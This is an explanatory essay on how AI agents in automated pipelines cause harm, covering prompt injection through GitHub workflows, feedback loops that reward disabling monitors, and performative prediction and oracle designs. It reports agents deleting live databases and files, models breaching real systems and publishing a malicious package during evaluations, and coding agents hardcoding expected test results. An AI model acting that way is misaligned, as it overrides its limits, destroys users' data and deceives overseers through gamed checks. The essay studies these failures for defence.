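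Programmers have dealt with similar mistakes for decades. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) classify improper output handling as an "output-to-execution" vulnerability and link it to two older kinds of flaw. One is failing to encode text for the program that receives it. The other is rebuilding a program's objects from untrusted data, which was also the flaw in Kimi-K3's import file.

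OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and checking its output before a program acts on it. For a database, the programmer can write the query in advance and leave a blank for a value, such as a customer's name. The database then treats whatever the model puts in the blank as data, even if it looks like a command. This restores the protection of narrow answers, because the model can choose only the value. A company that wants the model to write the whole query can't use this method. It can only restrict what the query can do, for instance by letting it read the database but not change it.

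### Commands that reached live systems

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call deleted both the database and the backups stored with it, and the company was offline for 30 hours.

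PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway, which published its own account. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It used an access token on the user's machine that allowed far more than the work required. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its interface for programs deleted the database immediately. Railway later recovered all the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

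A less well-documented case from September 2026 shows how much a command's effect depends on the machine it runs on. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock options. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent came across junctions, links that Windows displays much like ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, says the agent was Claude Code and the deletion took just over 100 seconds. On a machine without those links, the same clean-up might have done no harm.

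Models have also reached live systems during tests that their developers meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment in September. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it.

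In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the earlier record were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

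Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested its connection at length and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised that the internet was real, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

The models could therefore have worked out where they were, and Anthropic calls their behaviour biased and reckless. But Anthropic also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The network settings determine whether a model has an internet connection, even if it is told in the prompt that there is none. The model can learn about those settings only from the text it receives, and a good simulation returns much the same text as a real network.

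In the server example, an answer-only model receives the same first question whether the program's last line is `display` or `execute`, so it can't tell whether its command will be displayed or run. Developers therefore have to build the confinement into the system around the model and check it from outside.

### What makes code easier to control than advice

Advice to a person can also do great harm, and in some ways it is harder to control than code. In Yudkowsky's example, a patient believes a false prediction of death and commits suicide. An engineer can test a program repeatedly on a disposable copy of the database, with no network connection, but there is no comparable way to test a prediction on a patient. Sandboxes and permissions also limit what a program can do, whatever its code contains, and for some programs a machine-checked proof can cover every possible input.

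The benchmark by Wu and colleagues supports part of this argument. Each of its security tests fails on the flawed version of a program and passes on the repaired one, so a computer can detect these flaws once somebody knows what to look for. Different models also miss different flaws. None of the six models produced working, secure code in more than 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of them succeeded in 198. A second model reviewing the first might therefore catch some of its mistakes. To prevent invented package names altogether, *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model as it writes.

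Many of a program's effects are also easier to reverse than a person's decision. Railway restored the PocketOS database, and its changed interface now gives anyone who makes the same mistake two days to undo it. But a company can reverse only what it controls. Nobody can undo a leak of private data, and removing a malicious package from PyPI doesn't remove it from the machines that have installed it. Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't access them. The stock-options project kept a file history that could have helped restore its files, but the agent damaged that too.

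## Long chains of answers

PocketOS lost its database to a single call, but most automated work takes many steps. In that work, the scaffold records each answer and includes the record in the next question, as in the server example.

The simplest estimate of a chain's reliability treats its steps as independent. If each step succeeds with probability s, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability s^k. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. A chain has an even chance of success when it is ln(0.5) / ln(s) steps long.

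| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same arithmetic, a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the chain a model can complete. Improving from 99% to 99.9% makes the chain ten times as long. The formula assumes that the success rate stays the same and that nobody corrects a mistake.

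The formula is of limited use for judging safety, because a chain that fails often just leaves its job unfinished. If the steps were independent, 100 commands in one chain would do no more harm on average than 100 commands given in answer to separate questions. Chaining sometimes adds danger because one answer makes a later one worse, and sometimes reduces it because a later answer repairs an earlier one.

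### How mistakes spread

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

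Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the model's history. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no more resistant to it. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

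Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations. When the researchers supplied all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. GPT-5's result would require a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for newer models that reason before they act. But Sinha and colleagues reviewed notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Reasoning may stop a model from copying a wrong answer from its record, but it doesn't restore a file that an earlier command deleted, and the next answer has to start from the server in its current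 state.

Models can lose some kinds of information more easily than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time and number each one, without written reasoning. It never lost count in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although it handled the records about as well as before. In another test, Serval changed one number in the model's history to be 10 too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The reminder came from a program that already had the true count, and a real pipeline often lacks such a program.

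Researchers disagree about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord gave up the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the chance of failure per minute falls during a task.

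Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that data on agents' failures cannot show that the chance of failure at each step falls as a task goes on. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at every step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At the first step, 5.5% of runs fail. After 20 steps, most runs on hard tasks have already failed, so only about 2.2% of the surviving runs fail at the next step. The average failure rate has dropped by more than half, although the rate within each task never changed. A company therefore can't conclude from the success of its long runs that later steps are safer.

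Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning, worked through a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. A developer who tests a pipeline on short jobs will therefore overestimate how well it handles the opening steps of long ones.

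### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Agents repair many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using desktop programs and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In a typical case, an agent types an airport code into the browser's address bar, sees the wrong page and goes back.

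Other studies find much less recovery. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of that clustering may come from difficult tasks, which produce many mistakes whether or not one causes another.

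The studies define errors and repairs differently. Duan and colleagues include slips such as a click in the wrong field, and count a repair even if the agent later fails the task. Rahman and colleagues include only decisions that send the task off course, and the agent must finish the task for a repair to count. The repair rate also depends on the model. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps.

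The least encouraging results concern mistakes that cause no visible problem at first. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 619 failed runs from long office tasks that often involved several programs. In one, an agent checking subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post would have left the memo wrong. Mistakes in reading the screen, planning or deciding when to stop went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps.

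The researchers then restarted each model from points up to 25 steps after its own mistake. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. No model recovered when restarted 25 steps after the mistake. The scaffold kept only the latest 20 screenshots, so by then the screenshot of the mistake was gone. Telling the models which step and program to look at raised recovery by up to 20 points. These rates understate how often the models correct themselves, because the researchers used only failed runs. GPT 5.5 solved 85% of the tasks from a clean start.

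Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends largely on the feedback it gets. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often recovered from mistakes their reasoning had missed, because tests and error messages caught them. *ASIWorld* (2026) similarly found that most agents eventually dealt with explicit errors but lost track of details when nothing signalled a problem. However, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that ignore such signals and carry on as if a failed command had worked.

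In the server example, the alert is the signal, so the loop corrects only mistakes that keep the alert on. If the model's command fails, the alert stays on and the model gets another try. If the command frees up space by deleting the wrong files, the alert turns off and the loop ends.

Designers can make some chains extremely reliable by keeping the questions separate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each question asked for a single move and included only what that move required. The program sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

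p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives the whole chain about a 34% chance of being error-free, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The researchers' system completed the puzzle without a mistake. The method works only if somebody has defined the steps in advance and the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. If the model usually proposes the same bad command, voting will select it.

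Few real tasks divide so neatly, and their failures aren't spread evenly over the steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It cites Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and those rarely recovered. A few successful trials therefore reveal little about how bad a failed run can be.

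### Feedback that favours harmful answers

The loop on the server does more than give the model another try. It keeps going until something turns off the alert, so it selects answers by their effects. Suppose that of every 100 commands the model proposes, 9 free up space, 1 turns off the monitoring program and 90 achieve nothing. If the program runs one command and stops, it turns off the monitoring 1% of the time. If it continues until the alert stops, it turns off the monitoring 10% of the time, because it passes over the 90 useless commands and ends on one of the other 10. In general, if a is the chance of a proper repair on each attempt and b the chance of a harmful shortcut, the share of loops that end in the shortcut is

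b / (a + b)

This share grows as the proper repair gets harder. If the model lacks permission to delete anything, a is zero, and given enough attempts the loop always ends with the monitoring off. The formula assumes the model learns nothing between attempts. A model that sees its failures may find a proper repair sooner or move on to more drastic commands. Failed attempts can also have side effects, which build up with every pass.

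This weakens the fifth protection, no reward for effects. Even if developers never scored the model on the effects of its answers, the program around it now does. Developers can also feed the results back into training, but the selection happens even if they don't.

Alexander Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that feedback in the prompt can lead a language model to exploit a flawed score without any change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites that work and compares three ways of optimizing for a score: training the model, picking the best of many answers, and revising the prompt. In an example of prompt revision, a company's system looked for defects and explained its findings, and another model graded the explanations. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted words that the grader scored highly, and its findings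 were no more precise than before. A person can read a revised prompt more easily than a model's weights, but a small change in wording can have unexpected effects.

Current coding agents show the same problem on a larger scale. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave them 30 tasks, from building a small file reader to building a complete operating system. The agents could run one set of tests any number of times and use the results to improve their code. A second, hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query.

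Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. On the hidden tests, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on the visible ones, depending on how the outer program chose which version to improve. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. More rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, because a program whose features work separately but not together may just be unfinished. Other cases are clearer. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, but instead wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the visible tests and looked up the expected results.

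Hidden tests can reveal poor work but not damage elsewhere on the machine. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest folder it could find and completed the build, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. The folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

### Instructions from outside

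The record also contains text that neither the company nor the model wrote, such as web pages, emails and log entries. Somebody can plant instructions in that text, and the model may follow them. An answer-only model misled this way gives a bad answer. A person reading it may find it odd and ignore it, but in a pipeline a program acts on it.

The instructions can also pass through a step that seems harmless. Suppose a shop has one model summarise customers' emails and another read the summaries and issue refunds. If an email contains a sentence that sounds like a refund rule and the summary repeats it, the refund model receives that sentence from the company's own system. Unless the scaffold keeps trusted instructions separate from outside data, nothing marks the sentence as coming from outside the company. The shop may miss this risk because the summarising model can't move money itself.

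A summary can also lose the company's own rules. Scaffolds often shorten a long record to make room, and *The Horizon Gap* cites research showing that this can erase safety rules given at the start. A summary may drop a rule such as "never delete the auditor's files" because it looks irrelevant to the task until the model is about to break it.

The best measurements come from automated software projects. Many projects let an AI agent review code that outsiders submit. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's agent for this purpose, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. These counts include projects where a person has to approve each run.

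The researchers built temporary projects on GitHub and attacked the agents through material that any outsider could submit. Of the 69 routes they tried, 14 succeeded. Agents from each of the four providers they tested had at least one serious failure, such as exposing a project's access credentials. The researchers expected GitHub's own restrictions to block many of the 69 routes, so 14 in 69 is not the chance that a typical attack works.

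Better models solve only part of the problem. According to Isbarov and colleagues, leading models increasingly resist instructions in the ordinary text of a submission. The most serious attacks used files that came with the outsider's code but that the agent's software treats as instructions from the project's owner. A model that faithfully follows its owner's instructions can still do what the attacker wants if the software mistakes the attacker's instructions for the owner's.

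Simulated tests missed most of these failures. The researchers ran the same 69 routes through three established simulators. The best, AgentDojo, rated 10 of the 14 successful attacks as safe, and the other two missed all 14. The simulators didn't reproduce the files and credentials on a real machine. AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 attacks that the real system blocked.

A maintainer can prevent all of these attacks by refusing to let the agent run on a suspicious submission, but that submission then gets no automatic review. If the maintainer approves the run, the agent is as exposed to the attacks as before.

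### Harmless steps, harmful results

Checking every command separately would still miss some harm, because commands that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose the company keeps two copies of its old orders. Deleting either copy does no damage as long as the other exists. But if a checker approves each deletion because there is another copy, and doesn't know about the first deletion when it considers the second, the company loses both.

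A checker that looks at the current state of the server would stop the second deletion. In other cases, the checker must keep a record of what has already happened. When Llama 3.1 got around a $1,000 limit by sending $1,000 twice, each transfer was within the limit, and only a running total would have revealed the problem. A programmer can easily add a running total after working out which quantity to track. The same difficulty arises with information, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of the two 5-bit answers.

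Permissions combine in the same way. Isbarov and colleagues use programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. A company may have good reasons to grant each ability, but together they let a stranger ask for the data and receive it through steps the system is allowed to take.

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a more gradual version, in which small errors, noisy tool results and slightly poor choices accumulate until the outcome is unsafe. This can happen without an attacker, and there may be no single step that a reviewer would have objected to.

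The steps may belong to different companies. For example, a company's agent might delete local files because a storage provider has a copy, while the provider's agent deletes that copy because the company still has the originals. Both copies would be lost, yet each company could inspect every command its own agent ran and find nothing wrong. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

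Within one company, a checker could read the whole record instead of one command at a time. Models are not yet good at this. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Finding the exact step is harder than noticing that something went wrong, so a checker that only has to raise an alarm may do better. But human annotators had marked a wrong step in each of these runs, and a harmful combination of harmless steps may not contain one.

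## When the effects of answers feed back into the model

Switching from `display` to `execute` at first leaves the fifth protection in place, so the model still isn't rewarded for the effects of its answers. This protection weakens when a forecast changes the event it describes, or when developers later train a model on the results.

Suppose a model publishes the chance q that a bank will fail within a month. Large depositors run programs that withdraw their money whenever q is above 0.5. A bank that loses those deposits fails with probability 0.9, and a bank that keeps them fails with probability 0.05. If the model publishes 0.9, the programs withdraw the money and the chance of failure is 0.9. If it publishes 0.05, the money stays and the chance is 0.05. Both forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the model should publish.

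When a prediction changes its own outcome because someone or something acts on it, machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction. The idea is much older than the name. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier versions from several fields, such as the self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology and reflexivity in economics.

### Why automatic thresholds make it worse

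Let q be the chance of failure that the model forecasts, and let f(q) be the actual chance of failure after it publishes q. A forecast is consistent if it is still right once published, so that q = f(q).

Suppose people, rather than programs, read the forecasts, and a higher forecast makes them somewhat more likely to move their money. If the bank's chance of failing after a forecast of q is f(q) = 0.05 + 0.3q, the only consistent forecast is 0.05 / 0.7, or about 0.07. A forecast of 0.9 would now be wrong, because publishing it would raise the chance of failure to only 0.32. The model could find the consistent forecast by trial and error. If it publishes 0.05, the true chance is 0.065. If it then publishes 0.065, the true chance is 0.0695, and each further round removes 70% of the remaining error.

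The comparison is slightly biased against the programs, because these people also react less strongly overall. The table adds a case in which the programs can do as much damage as before, but their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the risk grows in proportion to the share of deposits withdrawn. It also adds a program that lends money to banks in trouble.

| Who responds | Chance of failure after forecast q | Consistent forecasts |
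|---|---|---|
| Programs that all withdraw above 0.5 | 0.9 if q is above 0.5, otherwise 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.9 |
| People who react gradually | 0.05 + 0.3q | About 0.07 |
| Programs with evenly spread thresholds | 0.05 + 0.85q | About 0.33 |
| A program that lends above 0.5 | 0.05 if q is above 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | None |

Spreading the thresholds leaves a single consistent forecast, so the ambiguity comes from the programs all acting at the same threshold. People react at different points because they differ in how nervous they are and what else they have read. Programs that share a default setting of 0.5 all react at once, and they may finish before the bank can publish its accounts. The bank still isn't safe with the thresholds spread, since a one-in-three chance of failure is far worse than 0.05.

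The lending program causes a different problem, which is that no forecast is right. If the model forecasts a 0.9 probability that a bank will fail, the program makes a loan that saves it. If the forecast is 0.05, the program makes no loan and the bank probably fails. Economists proved in 1954 that a consistent forecast always exists if the response to it is continuous, but this program's response jumps at a threshold, so the proof doesn't apply.

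Scoring the model on what happens after it publishes gives it an incentive to choose among outcomes. If the penalty is the squared error, a consistent forecast p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). That is 0.0475 for the forecast of 0.05 and 0.09 for the forecast of 0.9, so the score happens to favour the forecast that lets the bank survive. But if a run on the bank made failure 99% certain, a forecast of 0.99 would have an expected penalty of only 0.0099. Training would then favour the forecast that makes the bank fail, because its failure would be easier to predict than its survival.

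The gradual human response doesn't remove this incentive. The expected penalty is 0.066 for the consistent forecast of 0.07, but only 0.05 for a forecast of 0. The lower forecast is false, but it calms depositors, which makes failures, and therefore large errors, less common.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

The counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by scoring the model only on answers that nobody saw. In the bank example, a scaffold could hide a randomly chosen 1% of forecasts from everyone, wait a month to see whether the bank failed, and reward the model for accuracy. The model gets no reward for the other forecasts, and the depositors' programs receive them only after the model has shut down.

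When the forecast is hidden, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the bank fails with probability 0.05. A forecast of 0.05 then has an expected penalty of 0.0475, compared with 0.77 for a forecast of 0.9. What the programs do on the other 99% of occasions doesn't affect the score, so causing a run wouldn't improve the model's score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with no forecast earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network learned only from occasions when its forecast was hidden, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not reach zero, because it kept predicting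 what companies would have earned without a public forecast.

That gap is sometimes useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help prevent the predicted outcome. In the lending example, the oracle would report 0.9, the program would lend, and the bank would probably survive. At other times, users want to know what will happen once they have the answer, which the oracle doesn't predict.

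### Hiding answers from a pipeline

Automation makes it easier to hide answers. A scaffold can withhold a forecast from a program with one line of code, whereas a person might look at it anyway or hear about it from a colleague. Higher volume also helps, because the model learns only from hidden answers. Hiding 1% of answers produces 10,000 scored examples in 100 days at 10,000 questions a day, but takes nearly three years at 1,000 a day.

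Hiding answers leaves the work that depended on them undone. If the model gives 10,000 answers a day, the company in the server example would have to handle 100 problems without it. The company could hide fewer answers, but then the model would learn more slowly.

Many scaffolds also often respond to a missing answer by sending the question again or switching to a backup model, which Armstrong and O'Rourke specifically warn against. If a second oracle answers the bank question and its forecast reaches the depositors, the first oracle's hidden forecast is no longer about a world without forecasts. The first oracle may then score best by predicting the effect of the second oracle's forecast.

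A cautious fallback can do the same damage. Suppose the depositors' programs treat a missing forecast as a bad sign and withdraw. They then cause a run whenever the forecast is hidden, the bank fails with probability 0.9, and the oracle learns to report 0.9. When the programs later receive that forecast, they withdraw again. So the design is only as safe as the pipeline's behavior when it gets no answer, and engineers rarely choose that behavior with an oracle's training in mind.

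Questions about actions are the hardest to score. Whether a bank fails becomes known without any test, but a forecast for "How likely is this command to clear the alert?" can be checked only if somebody runs the command. On occasions when the forecast is hidden, the company would have to run commands anyway, including some that the model predicted would fail. It could do this on a disposable copy of the server, but could hardly do so on the live one.

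*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model's planning, so users receive every answer. This would remove most of the drawback of hiding answers. It would also remove the real cases of hidden answers, which could reveal a mistake in how the model represents a world without its answers.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, rejects counterfactual questions because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, so Heitzig keeps that influence and tries to remove the oracle's choice among consistent answers.

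In one example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the actual probability of success, though the result at 0.8 is unstable. By picking one of these numbers, the oracle sets the company's chance of success, and the question gives it no basis for choosing among them.

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities C instead. For any set C′ it might have reported, let f(C′) be the probability that would result. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

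C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C }

If a reader acts on any part of the answer, the resulting probability is still in the set, and every value in the set would result from acting on some part of it. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists and that it shrinks to a single number if the answer has no effect on the outcome. The rule fixes the answer in advance, so the oracle can't choose between answers.

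For the bank, the calculation starts from the probability of failure with no forecast, which is 0.05. Publishing {0.05} also leads to 0.05, so the smallest set contains only that number. The set leaves out 0.9, which is equally consistent, because the calculation never reaches it from the starting point. Heitzig therefore offers a second version that must include every consistent single forecast. If the depositors' programs react to the highest number in a set, this version gives {0.05, 0.9}.

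A person can learn from the second version that the bank's survival depends on what depositors believe. A program, however, has to either withdraw or not, and if it acts on the highest number, publishing the honest set causes the run. This moves the choice from the oracle to a line in the depositors' code. People can read and change that line, which is an improvement, but it doesn't protect the bank.

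### When results become training data

In the cases so far, the model has been scored only on its forecasts, if at all. Companies that run models in pipelines also record what the models did, whether users accepted it and whether the task succeeded, and they can use any of these records for training.

Training a model on task success selects it for the effects of its answers. Suppose one version of a model clears 80% of server alerts by making proper repairs. Another version makes the same repairs but turns off the monitoring program when it gets stuck, which raises its rate to 95%. If developers reward cleared alerts, training favours the second version. A feedback loop can also select such a shortcut without training, but the preference ends when the loop does. Training stores the preference in the model's weights, so it persists when the model is used on other servers and for other customers.

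User acceptance rewards whatever people approve, so it is less safe than a person's involvement makes it look. Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of the clearly dangerous commands planted in their sessions, and a model trained on those approvals would learn to treat such commands as acceptable. OpenAI had a milder problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

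Plain logs contain no reward, but they can still make a model's earlier mistakes look correct. If the model keeps publishing a 0.9 chance of failure for a certain type of bank, and those forecasts trigger withdrawals, the logs will show that about 90% of those banks failed. A new model trained on these logs will also forecast 0.9, unless the logs record the earlier forecasts and the withdrawals that followed. Developers who keep whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release also select for influence, even if they never write a reward for it.

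Answers can also pass a preference on to another model, even when their content looks meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy on the numbers alone. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had learned to behave badly, nearly 10% of the new model's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with under 1% in control runs. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They proved that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output moves the second model towards the first, whatever the output is about.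 In their experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the models had different origins.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a few tokens that models with different preferences would have written differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually stopped it too. A company that trains each version of its model on the last version's logs still has reason to worry, because such versions often share their starting weights. Restricting the model to narrow answers doesn't prevent the transfer, and neither does having a person review logs that contain only numbers.

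### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most developed attempt to keep the effects of answers out of training comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this aim with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also forecasts the result. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. LawZero wants a predictor that has never gained anything from making its own predictions come true.

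The proposed predictor, part of a design called Scientist AI, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data present measurements and proved theorems as facts, and most other text as a record that somebody wrote it. A thousand web pages declaring that the Earth is flat would then teach the predictor about the people who wrote them, without training it to repeat the claim.

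Training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed dataset and fixed starting assumptions. To make training consequence-invariant, Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out training on task success or user approval, and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release.

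The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. For the bank, a scaffold would query the predictor with "If we published 0.9, how likely would the bank be to fail?" and repeat the question for other values. If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold applies written, audited rules to select one, such as the one with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 0.05 here. If none is consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an unsolved problem. Heitzig proposes replacing the audited choice with the smallest set.

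The results of published answers may enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor can then learn that a forecast of 0.9 caused a run on a bank, without ever being rewarded for causing one.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Roughly, if two futures were equally likely beforehand, training must treat them alike, so that swapping them would change nothing. In their example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the move. A predictor could steer the counter to 5 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. A predictor that is fully invariant to such swaps can't do this, because swapping up and down would turn the target into −5. It could still steer the counter to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends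 on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

### The safety theorem

Even with no reward for effects, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The theorem limits the chance of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. They put the predictor behind a check that withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high. The predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this check, it would raise the probability of the event by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers.

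The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. Before training, a predictor's weights are random, and some fraction of the predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training then makes some predictors more likely than others, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band.

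Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band (this limit is R_shell), and that training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000. Then after training, at most one in a million is dangerous in each band, and the same limit holds for the average over all bands, which is all the proof needs. If R_shell were one in a thousand, the limit after training would be 1, so every predictor could be dangerous.

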